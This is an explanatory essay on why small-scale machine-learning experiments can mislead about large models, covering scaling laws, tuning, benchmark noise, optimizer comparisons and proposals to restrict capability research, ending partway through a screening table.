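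Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read one base model's reasoning for 25 difficult GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could extend the range of problems a model solved.

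Bansal and colleagues got a different result. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to their partly pretrained model, its scores rose with both one attempt and 32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved the single-attempt score but slightly lowered the 32-attempt score, so they attribute the narrowing to fine-tuning. That cannot fully explain the earlier findings, because Yue also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in the mathematics experiments. The number of attempts may account for part of the difference, since some base models overtook their trained versions only after many more than 32 attempts.

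The chess experiments support both sides. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A move with a 4% probability has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so training can find and reinforce it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that there is nothing to reinforce if the right answer never appears. It proposes a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems meant to take the model beyond what its base version could solve.

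## Why can a small test favour the wrong method?

Results from small tests are biased when the tests use much less data than the full-size run, when a different resource is the bottleneck, or when the method solves a problem that does not arise in small models. They are also noisy, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than the gain a researcher is looking for. Repeating a test reduces only the noise. Nobody knows how often small tests lead researchers to reject a good method, because they rarely try the rejected methods at larger scale.

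### Built-in assumptions and scarce data

A method trained on a different sample of the same data would make somewhat different predictions. Statisticians therefore split its expected squared error on a new example into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over many possible training samples. *Variance* is how much the prediction changes between samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A method with strong built-in assumptions can fit fewer patterns, so its variance is low, but its bias is high if those assumptions are wrong. More data reduces the variance but not that bias.

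Suppose a rigid method has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, while a flexible method has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 10/n. Ignoring noise, the rigid method's error with 100 examples is 0.05 and the flexible method's is 0.11. The errors are equal at 300 examples. With 3,000, the rigid method's error is still 0.040, while the flexible method's has fallen to 0.013. A test with 100 examples therefore correctly identifies the better method for that amount of data, but not for more than 300 examples.

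In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), Ng and Jordan compared two simple ways of sorting examples into two classes, such as sick and healthy patients. Naive Bayes measures how common each feature is in each class and combines the results as if the features were independent. Logistic regression gives every feature a weight and adjusts all the weights together. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate. But the number of examples it needs to approach its best accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of features, while the number naive Bayes needs, under suitable conditions, grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

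The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of a class, the chance that one estimated frequency is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). With n features and two classes there are 2n frequencies, so the chance that any of them is that far off is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). Setting this equal to a tolerable risk δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

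For an error of at most 0.1 and a risk of 5%, 100 features require about 450 examples of each class, and 10,000 features require only about 680.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small datasets. Naive Bayes usually did better with little training data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. In a few cases it never caught up, which they attributed to the datasets being too small. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted six such cases and doubted that the pattern was reliable. On the eight datasets with continuous features, they also tried a relative of naive Bayes that allows features to be correlated. It generally did better than logistic regression on small training sets and about equally well on large ones. This suggests that an assumption need not hurt a method on large datasets if it is close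 to the truth.

Learning curves also crossed in language processing. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), by Banko and Brill at Microsoft, compared several methods for choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so they could collect a billion words of training data, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. One method, little more than a lookup table, recorded the words immediately before and after the gap and chose the answer that had appeared most often between them. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that this method was among the best at one million words and the worst at one billion. Banko and Brill did not tune any of the methods, and tuning could have changed the ranking at either size.

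Combining three of the methods by a vote improved accuracy on very small training sets, added little beyond one million words, and lowered accuracy on the largest sets. Voting cancels out errors that the methods do not share, and the methods shared more errors as the training data grew. When one of two methods was wrong, the other was right 26% of the time at one million words and 16% at one billion.

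A larger reversal appeared in machine translation in 2017. Researchers trained a neural network and an older statistical system on various fractions of 386 million English words with Spanish translations. They scored both with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With about 380,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the statistical system 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system led by 25.7 to 24.7, and with the full set by 31.1 to 28.4. Anyone who had tested only the smallest fraction would have had good reason to reject the neural system.

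More data can also make a refinement unnecessary. Older language models predicted a word by counting how often it had followed the previous few words. Most long phrases never appear even in a large text, so developers used *smoothing* to estimate how likely the missing ones were. Kneser-Ney smoothing does this carefully. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, proposed a crude alternative called Stupid Backoff. If the phrase has appeared, the score is a ratio of counts:

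score = count(context and word) / count(context)

When a sequence of words does not appear in the training text, Stupid Backoff drops the earliest word of the context, tries again and multiplies the result by 0.4. The scores do not add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities. Yet as the training text grew, the method approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method, without clearly overtaking it. It also required little enough computation to use on 1.8 trillion tokens.

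### When time runs out before the data

Stupid Backoff did well partly because computation, not text, had become the bottleneck. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, use this difference to define scale. A small-scale problem is one where the number of examples limits the result, and a large-scale problem is one where computing time does. They divide the avoidable error into three parts:

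avoidable error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error remains because even the best model of the chosen type is imperfect. Estimation error comes from the finite number of examples. Optimization error arises when training stops before it finds the parameters that fit those examples best. With few examples and plenty of time, a researcher can reduce optimization error almost to zero. When time is short, that precision wastes time the computer could have used to process more examples.

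Ordinary gradient descent calculates the average gradient over all n examples before each update. *Stochastic* gradient descent updates the parameters after a single random example, so its steps are cheap but erratic. The time each needs to get within ρ of the lowest possible training error is roughly proportional to

n·ln(1/ρ) for ordinary gradient descent, and 1/ρ for stochastic gradient descent

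With 1,000 examples and a ρ of one millionth, ordinary gradient descent has to process about 14,000 examples, counting repeats, and the stochastic version a million. With a billion examples and a ρ of one thousandth, ordinary gradient descent has to process about seven billion and the stochastic version about 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. The lower precision is often good enough because the other two errors are larger.

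Stochastic gradient descent, which Meta AI (2018) dates to 1951, is a poor optimizer but often the best way to learn from a very large dataset. It took 1.4 seconds to train a simple classifier on 781,265 news articles, while two specialized programs took 66 and 23,642 seconds. All three classifiers had a test error of about 6.0%.

A similar change in the limiting resource explains why some standard advice from image recognition fails for language models. In Xiao's experiments, L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, added six points to a small ResNet's ImageNet accuracy. In a language model with 151 million parameters, the same kind of penalty lowered the loss only from 2.980 to 2.975. The language model trained on so much text that it could not memorize it, and its losses on its training text and new text were almost the same.

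That language model was tiny by current standards, so a small model can give accurate results about regularization if the test has the same bottleneck as the full-size run. A short run on plentiful text has that bottleneck, unlike repeated training on a small benchmark dataset.

### Problems that only large runs have

Some methods solve a problem that small models do not have. One example is the cost of attention, which depends on the length of the text. By the estimate Xiao uses, each layer of a standard transformer has about 12·d² parameters, where d is the model's width, and processing a token takes one multiplication for each. The attention layer also has to compare the token with earlier ones and combine their values. In a text of n tokens, there are n/2 earlier tokens on average, and each takes about 2·d multiplications, or n·d altogether. The cost of attention relative to the rest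 is therefore

n·d / (12·d²) = n / (12·d)

This computation equals 4% of the rest of the model's compute at 128 tokens and a width of 256, as in the largest of the small models that Gundlach and colleagues compared with LSTMs. It equals 267% at 131,072 tokens and a width of 4,096. A method that removed it would reduce total compute by 4% in the small model and 73% in the large one. A researcher who had only the small model would reject the method if it also made predictions slightly worse.

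Long runs also have more opportunities to fail. Suppose the loss has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of jumping and never recovering. A test of 10,000 steps would fail 1% of the time, but a run of a million steps would fail 63% of the time. A technique that prevents these failures would seem pointless in the short test. In practice, instability can also increase with model size, which would make the difference larger.

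A method that wins a small test may need too much memory or time to run on a much larger dataset. Banko and Brill found that their methods stored more and more information as the training text grew, and one of the five methods in their companion paper could not run on more than 100 million words. A comparison at one million words, the usual size at the time, would not have revealed this problem.

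### Gains too small for the benchmark

Sometimes a method does help the small model, but the benchmark does not show it. If small models fail nearly every question, as they do on hard mathematics tests, their scores stay near zero with or without the new method. On easier tests, random variation can hide the gain. Heineman and colleagues tested 30 successive versions of a billion-parameter model from the end of a single training run, and their scores on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points.

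They measure how useful a benchmark is by comparing two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, for a group of different models

noise = standard deviation / average score, for the last few versions of one model

HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, has little noise, but models trained on different datasets get similar scores on it. ARC Challenge separates the models better but is noisier. The ratio of signal (how well a benchmark separates models) to noise predicted how often small models would rank datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement.

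Heineman and colleagues also trained ten models that differed only in their starting parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks with more variation in scores between these models also had more variation within a single training run. Researchers can therefore estimate a benchmark's noise from a single run.

A simple calculation shows how easily noise can hide a real gain. Suppose a new method raises the average score by 0.5 points, and scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher trains r models with each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

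√(2/r)

A small test can favour the wrong method because models trained with the same method score differently. Suppose one method is better by 0.5 points on average, and each method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one model per method, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the better method scores lower 36% of the time. With five models per method, the better method's average score is lower 21% of the time, and with 20 models per method, 6% of the time.

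This kind of error does not favour either method, but a cautious rule for adopting new methods can favour the existing one. Suppose a team accepts a new method only if it wins by two standard deviations, which is 2.8 points with one model per method. The method in the example would pass only 5% of the time, and the team could reject ten such improvements that together would have added five points.

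### Which errors does repetition remove?

| Cause | What the small test tends to favour | Would more runs of the same size help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Methods with strong assumptions | No |
| A different limiting resource | Methods that extract the most from each example | No |
| A problem that is absent in small models | Doing without the remedy | No |
| A benchmark that is too hard | Neither method | Very little |
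| Variation between runs | Neither, unless the rule demands a clear win | Yes |

Poorly chosen hyperparameters can favour either method, and repeating the test with the same settings does not correct that. A researcher can sometimes predict which method a systematic error will favour. If a flexible method narrowly loses to a rigid one on a small dataset, it has a better chance of winning with more data, so it is worth testing again on a larger dataset. The vision transformer's early results on ImageNet fit this pattern. A narrow loss on a noisy benchmark, by contrast, is weak evidence about either method.

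### Why missed successes go uncounted

According to Heineman and colleagues, many research projects compare methods on small models and then scale up the best one. This makes it hard to count how many good methods the small tests reject. Suppose that 20 of 100 new methods would help a large model, and that the small test passes 80% of these and 20% of the others. It passes 16 good methods and 16 bad ones. The large trials then reveal the 16 bad ones, but nobody learns that four of the rejected methods were good. The large trials would have given the same results if the small test had wrongly rejected 40 good methods.

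The known reversals were discovered because someone had another reason to run a large trial. Google already had 300 million labelled images when it tested the vision transformer, and large language models already existed when researchers tried chain-of-thought prompts. These examples cannot show how common reversals are, because many reversals are never discovered, while dramatic ones attract more attention than the many occasions when the small test was right.

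Studies that test every candidate at several scales give better evidence. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* tested techniques for older language models on three or four amounts of data to find out which improved with more text and which got worse. Tay and colleagues compared architectures at several scales, and DataDecide compared datasets. Even these studies include only candidates that already looked promising enough to test.

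Picking the best of many methods can also make a gain seem to fade at scale. Suppose 25 equally good methods each get one trial, and chance varies the scores with a standard deviation of one point. The winner will score about two points above the methods' true average. In a larger trial it will probably lose most of this lead, and researchers may conclude that the method does not work at scale when it never had an advantage.

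### Do good ideas work at every scale?

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a post that advises AI safety researchers on choosing projects, recommends discarding any idea that does not work on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. It argues that good ideas apply to all model sizes and domains, and that a method which works only in today's language models may depend on features that future systems will not have. The tests also take very little compute. The post reports training 256 small networks in 15 seconds on one GPU.

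As evidence, the post lists ideas that early MNIST experiments helped to establish, including convolutional networks, dropout and the Adam optimizer. But these ideas all passed the test, so the list can't show whether others failed on MNIST and would have worked elsewhere. The listed ideas don't always help, either. Dropout made a small LSTM worse in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

One commenter objects that MNIST is so easy that logistic regression can solve it, while many good ideas need a harder task to show any benefit. The author agrees that the assumption behind the rule is false, partly because language models succeed by exploiting patterns in language that images of digits lack. The rule is better understood as a way to search quickly, suited to someone who has many ideas and little compute and is willing to lose some good ideas. An idea's failure on MNIST is weak evidence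 that it would fail in a large model.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In his view, general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually outperform these programs by a large margin. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves defeated those that relied on human understanding of the game.

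Bias and variance explain part of this pattern. Building human knowledge into a method reduces variance when data is scarce, but mistakes in that knowledge become the main source of error when data is plentiful. Xue and Titterington's comparison shows, however, that roughly correct knowledge need not become a handicap. Sutton selected his examples from contests whose outcome he already knew, and his essay offers no way to calculate when a general method will overtake a specialized one, which may never happen within a team's fixed budget.

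It is also hard to say in advance which method counts as general. Sutton counts convolutional networks among the general methods that won in computer vision, because they replaced hand-designed features. A year later, the vision transformer's developers treated convolution as a built-in assumption that a network could learn to do without. Convolutional networks later matched vision transformers when trained on four billion images, so the assumption was not an obvious handicap even at that scale.

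## How much of the problem is poor tuning, and can careful small experiments avoid it?

Poor tuning explains many misleading results from small experiments. It can hide the value of a good method or make a new method look better than it is. Researchers who try hundreds of settings on models of several sizes can usually tell which of two designs is better within the range they tested, and whether its lead is growing. They can't reliably predict how the designs would compare at thousands of times the compute, and the approach does not yet extend to comparing training data.

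### Crossovers that came from the settings

Xiao describes three crossovers in language models and could explain two of them. In the first, a constant learning rate did as well as one that falls in proportion to width, but only up to a width of 1,024. With the constant rate, models improved smoothly with size until, at a width of 3,072, the loss jumped early in training and the final result was worse than the trend. Xiao added QK-norm, an extra normalization inside the attention layers, which removed the jump and improved the larger models. But lowering the learning rate with width also removed the jump, and it improved the large models whether or not they had QK-norm, so a researcher who stopped at QK-norm would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

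A short calculation shows why width matters. Each output of a layer is a sum of w(i) × x(i) over d inputs, where d is the width. AdamW, the standard optimizer, moves every parameter w(i) by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however large or small its gradient is. For inputs similar to those the model has just learned from, these moves all push the output in the same direction, so it changes by about

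η × d × (typical size of an input)

For each step to change the outputs by the same amount in a wider model, the learning rate η has to fall as 1/d, where d is the width. Xiao's two rules, a constant rate and one that falls as 1/d, gave the same rate at a width of 1,024. At 3,072, the constant rate was three times as high as the other, so each step changed the outputs about three times as much.

The second crossover involved *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. One recipe used the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and starting parameters to a model's width, and kept weight decay constant, as μP's developers recommended. The other lowered both the learning rate and weight decay in proportion to width. The μP recipe did better in small models and worse in large ones. Xiao suggests this probably happened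 because μP assumes every model trains for the same number of steps, whereas he trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. The larger models therefore trained for more steps, so the constant pull acted on them more often and kept their parameters too small.

The third crossover, between the standard recipe and one that rescales the gradients, remains unexplained. In small models, rescaling lowered the loss and made the results less sensitive to the learning rate, which would normally be a good sign, but it lost its advantage in larger models. Rescaling may become harmful in large models, or it may need a different learning-rate rule from Xiao's, which he worked out for the standard recipe.

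### Optimizers that beat a badly tuned rival

Poor tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Many papers propose optimizers that supposedly train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, yet most developers have kept AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to find out why in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters.

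For a fairer comparison, the team tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change met that threshold. They did this for models with 130 to 520 million parameters and for several training lengths. They then calculated each optimizer's speedup, which is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimizer needs.

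No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimizers' speedup had shrunk to about 1.1, and they no longer improved average benchmark scores. A fitted scaling law predicted that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing unfinished runs was unreliable too, because the loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best with up to four times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron did better at eight times.

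### Does the lead fade, or do the settings go wrong?

Developers cannot repeat such a search on a very large model, so they use *hyperparameter transfer*, in which they tune a small model thoroughly and calculate the large model's settings from a rule such as μP. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the new optimizers' lead fades mainly when researchers use the wrong rule.

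AdamW scales each parameter's update separately. Muon treats a layer's weight matrix as a unit and makes the update about equally strong in every direction. This limits how much a step can change the layer's outputs, so under μP the learning rate for the main layers stays constant with Muon as width grows, but has to fall as 1/width with AdamW. A comparison that scales both learning rates by the same rule can therefore handicap one of the optimizers.

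Qiu and colleagues tuned models with 190 million parameters and used the results to calculate settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. They scaled the learning rate according to μP and weight decay as 1/width, as Xiao had suggested. With these settings, Muon and two related optimizers remained about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When they used the same learning rate and weight decay for every size, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. When they scaled Muon's settings by AdamW's rule, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

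Small tuning errors have such large effects because loss changes so slowly with compute. If loss falls as C^(−α), then for small changes

relative change in compute ≈ (relative change in loss) / α

With α = 0.05, a speedup of 1.4 lowers the loss by less than 2% at the same compute, so slightly wrong settings can cancel the gain.

The disagreement remains open, because Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for the best value of each important hyperparameter, using twelve combinations of model size and training length, rather than simply reusing their small models' settings. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters showed that the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. But they checked this only for AdamW, so Muon's settings could have been worse. They also trained their largest models on up to eight times as many tokens per parameter as Qiu and colleagues, and used larger batches.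 Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, which shows that the optimizer works in a large run but not how much compute it saved.

Rules for transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones, such as μP, also have limits. The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and for several optimizers the best learning rate still changed with width until Qiu and colleagues added further corrections. They advise studying the rule more carefully before relying on it across more than a tenfold change in width. Xiao points out that width, depth, batch size and training length usually grow together, but μP mainly covers width.

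### How much tuning does a small model need?

Poorly tuned small models can also make scale look more valuable than it is. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) pretrained models with as few as 10,000 parameters and fine-tuned them on language tasks. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, they first gave every model the settings of BERT-Base, a much larger model. This made the small models perform worse than they could have, so each tenfold increase in parameters seemed to cut the error by 50%. When they tuned each size separately, the reduction was 40%, and the relationship between error and size fit a line much more closely (R² rose from 0.83 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit).

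Only four of the nine tasks had a fit above 0.95. On those tasks, researchers could also use results from small models to predict which of two pretraining objectives would be better for a larger model. The extra tuning used part of the compute saved by using small models.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how much tuning is enough. They trained over 3,800 models of one transformer design, with 4 to 268 million parameters, and set seven hyperparameters at random for each. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss at 268 million.

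| Settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | A visible law, but poor predictions |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Larger models needed fewer trials to find a good setting. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random trials have a 28% chance of finding at least one such setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model needs about 16 trials to reach 73%.

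Lourie and colleagues attribute part of this to the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter, γ, which fell as models grew. Near the best settings, loss rises with the square of the distance from them. The share of random trials that land within a distance r is proportional to r^γ, so the best of M trials lies at a distance of about M^(−1/γ), and

excess loss ∝ M^(−2/γ)

If four hyperparameters matter, running 16 times as many trials reduces the excess loss by a factor of four. If only one matters, it reduces the excess loss by a factor of 256, until random differences between runs become more important. In the largest models, the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, fell to about one.

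However, "close to the best loss" here means within 0.1 bits per character, which is about 0.3 in loss per token if a token has four or five characters. That is a loose standard, since differences of 0.02 were enough to change the ranking in the optimizer study. A large model may be easy to tune reasonably well but still hard to tune well enough to compare two good methods.

The way Lourie and colleagues counted parameters made little difference to their predictions of loss. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, who found that leaving embeddings out of the parameter count had led to a mistake in the 2020 scaling study about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. That division can be wrong even when the predicted loss is accurate.

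An extensive search of settings on small models takes relatively little compute, because training compute grows with the square of model size when each model gets the same number of tokens per parameter. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 settings at the smallest size therefore takes less than half a percent of the compute of that one large run.

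### Where should the normalization layers go?

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers inside the network at a similar scale. The 2017 design put them after each block's output had been added to its input (post-norm). In 2018, researchers moved them to the start of each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found that pre-norm worked better in most settings, but post-norm worked better for translation between languages with plentiful data. A theoretical analysis settled the question in 2020 by showing that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training.

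The team trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 settings at each size. Post-norm is harder to tune, so they tried about 512 settings at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. By the conversion above, all these runs together took as much compute as four or five runs of a one-billion-parameter model, mostly because of the 134-million-parameter models.

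Before comparing the designs, they checked whether the search had come close to the best settings, whether larger models were easier to tune, and whether models with the same loss scored about the same on simple benchmarks. They then fitted a scaling law to the two smaller sizes and tested it on the largest. Both designs followed a recognizable law, but post-norm was consistently harder to tune and its law fitted less well.

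Pre-norm did better over the range of sizes tested, and because post-norm got extra trials, unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result. The forecast for larger models depended on how the team fitted the curves. Post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one.

Both designs learned from the same text, so it is more natural to assume that they share a floor. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better where the data were most reliable and was easier to tune. This is a reasonable judgement, but they already knew the accepted answer. Researchers facing a new question would have had two fits that favoured different designs and no larger model to test them against.

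### How far can a fitted curve reach?

Even a well-tuned experiment measures each loss with some error, and extrapolation magnifies it. If the irreducible loss is known, a scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's prediction for a larger model is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weight of the measurement at size j is

1/K + (u* − ū)(u(j) − ū) / S

K is the number of model sizes in the experiment, u(j) is the logarithm of size j, and ū is the average of these logarithms. S is the sum of their squared distances from ū, and u* is the logarithm of the target size. The weight is largest for sizes at the ends of the range, and it grows as the target size gets farther from the sizes in the experiment.

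Suppose a researcher measures models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. If the reducible loss measured for the largest model is off by 1%, the predicted loss will be off by 1.6% at 268 million parameters and by 3.7% at 34 billion. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, a 3.7% error is equivalent to nearly 50% more compute, which is more than the advantage of the best optimizers. Predictions are steadier when the sizes are farther apart, so Lourie and colleagues recommend a few well-separated sizes over many similar ones.

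In practice, the irreducible loss is also unknown, which causes a larger problem. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs per model size, the curves agreed near the data but implied very different irreducible losses. The reducible part of the loss shrinks as models grow, so a comparison extrapolated far enough depends almost entirely on two poor estimates of irreducible loss.

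Other researchers have found fits from small models unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) trained models with 12 million to a billion parameters and refitted their scaling law in many ways. Leaving out the models above roughly 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best balance between parameters and tokens. Using one learning rate for all sizes could change it too. The paper also surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 19 provided analysis code and only 17 provided the underlying scores or models, so readers often can't check whether poor tuning affected a published law.

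### Does lower loss mean better benchmark scores?

Predicting benchmark scores is harder than predicting loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results from an earlier project on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy or showed no trend.

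The 39% figure describes one project, and the same paper shows how much such patterns depend on the experiment. Two projects had ten tasks in common, and on three of them the trends clearly differed between the projects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores moved up and down with scale in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Better measurement might therefore make more tasks predictable.

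Some later work is more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts scores directly from training compute instead of predicting the loss first. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, although benchmark forecasts are generally noisier than loss forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a two-parameter law that can fit accuracy once models do better than chance, but such a law can't predict when a model that is still guessing will start to succeed.

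Researchers may be able to compare two designs by their loss, without forecasting benchmark scores. If both designs are trained on the same data, models with the same loss tend to have about the same abilities, so the design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better. In the normalization experiment, models of both designs fell on the same curve relating loss to benchmark accuracy.

This reasoning fails when the training data differ. In the 2025 study, which of two training datasets ranked higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on program code. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to changes in the model. DataDecide showed that small models can still help choose training data, but it ranked datasets by results on the tasks themselves.

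### Which questions can a careful small study settle?

A careful small study can show which of two designs is better at the sizes it covers. If it covers several sizes, it can also show signs that the order may change at larger ones. The trend across Xiao's small models implied that the recipe with rescaled gradients would lose its lead, although the predicted crossover was at more than ten times the true compute. The forecast was too inaccurate to use for choosing a recipe for a large run, but the shrinking lead was a good reason to test a larger model.

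Multi-token prediction showed a weaker sign of this kind. Its relative deficit on the MBPP programming problems was slightly smaller at 600 million parameters than at 300 million, but both models solved so few problems that chance could have produced the difference.

More tuning does not help if the small model does not have the problem a method solves or the skill the method needs. A lower pretraining loss also does not guarantee that a design will gain more from reinforcement learning.

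A small study also can't rule out a later crossover. Every scaling law depends on rules for how width, depth, batch size, learning rate and other settings change with compute. Xiao argues that unless those rules are the best at every scale, a different set could produce a curve that crosses the first. He expects developers to keep testing promising ideas at increasing scales until a crossover appears or they are confident enough to risk a full-size run. He estimates that evaluating one idea this way may take days or weeks, a group of researchers and more than 100 GPUs.

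## What follows for rules that restrict research by its effect on AI capability?

Some proposals for slowing AI development would restrict research that makes AI much more capable or reduces the compute needed to train it. Officials could not enforce such a rule with small-scale tests alone, because some methods that matter at large scale show no advantage in those tests. A limit on compute would also make it harder to discover and use methods that help only at large scale. However, researchers developed many important methods with less compute than current proposals would allow.

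### What the proposals would restrict

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

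The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOPs, about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep a group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues add limits on research because better methods would erode the limits on compute. They use the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOPs today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and so would need no approval. They also worry about sudden jumps such as the transformer, and about approaches other than deep learning that might need far less compute.

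Article VIII of the draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
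- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments monitor, or prohibited. It could also change the definitions as the technology changes.

An official can recognise research on chip design from a description of the project. The first item on the list is harder to apply, because it depends on a future effect. Article VIII gives no test for predicting that effect and leaves the judgement to the office.

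In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The largest training runs would keep growing, from 10^26 FLOPs now to 10^32 in 2035, while the participating countries slowed progress in algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan slows algorithms because they spread to secret projects, while compute does not. This plan, too, requires officials to decide which algorithms are dangerous.

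### A screening example

Suppose officials use a small-scale test to screen 1,000 papers, 10 of which describe methods that would greatly improve large models. The test catches half of the important papers and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. It therefore flags 104 papers, 5 of them correctly, and misses 5 important ones. The table compares this test with three others. All the numbers are invented.

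| Important papers caught | False alarm rate | Papers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Important papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 104 | 5% | 5 |
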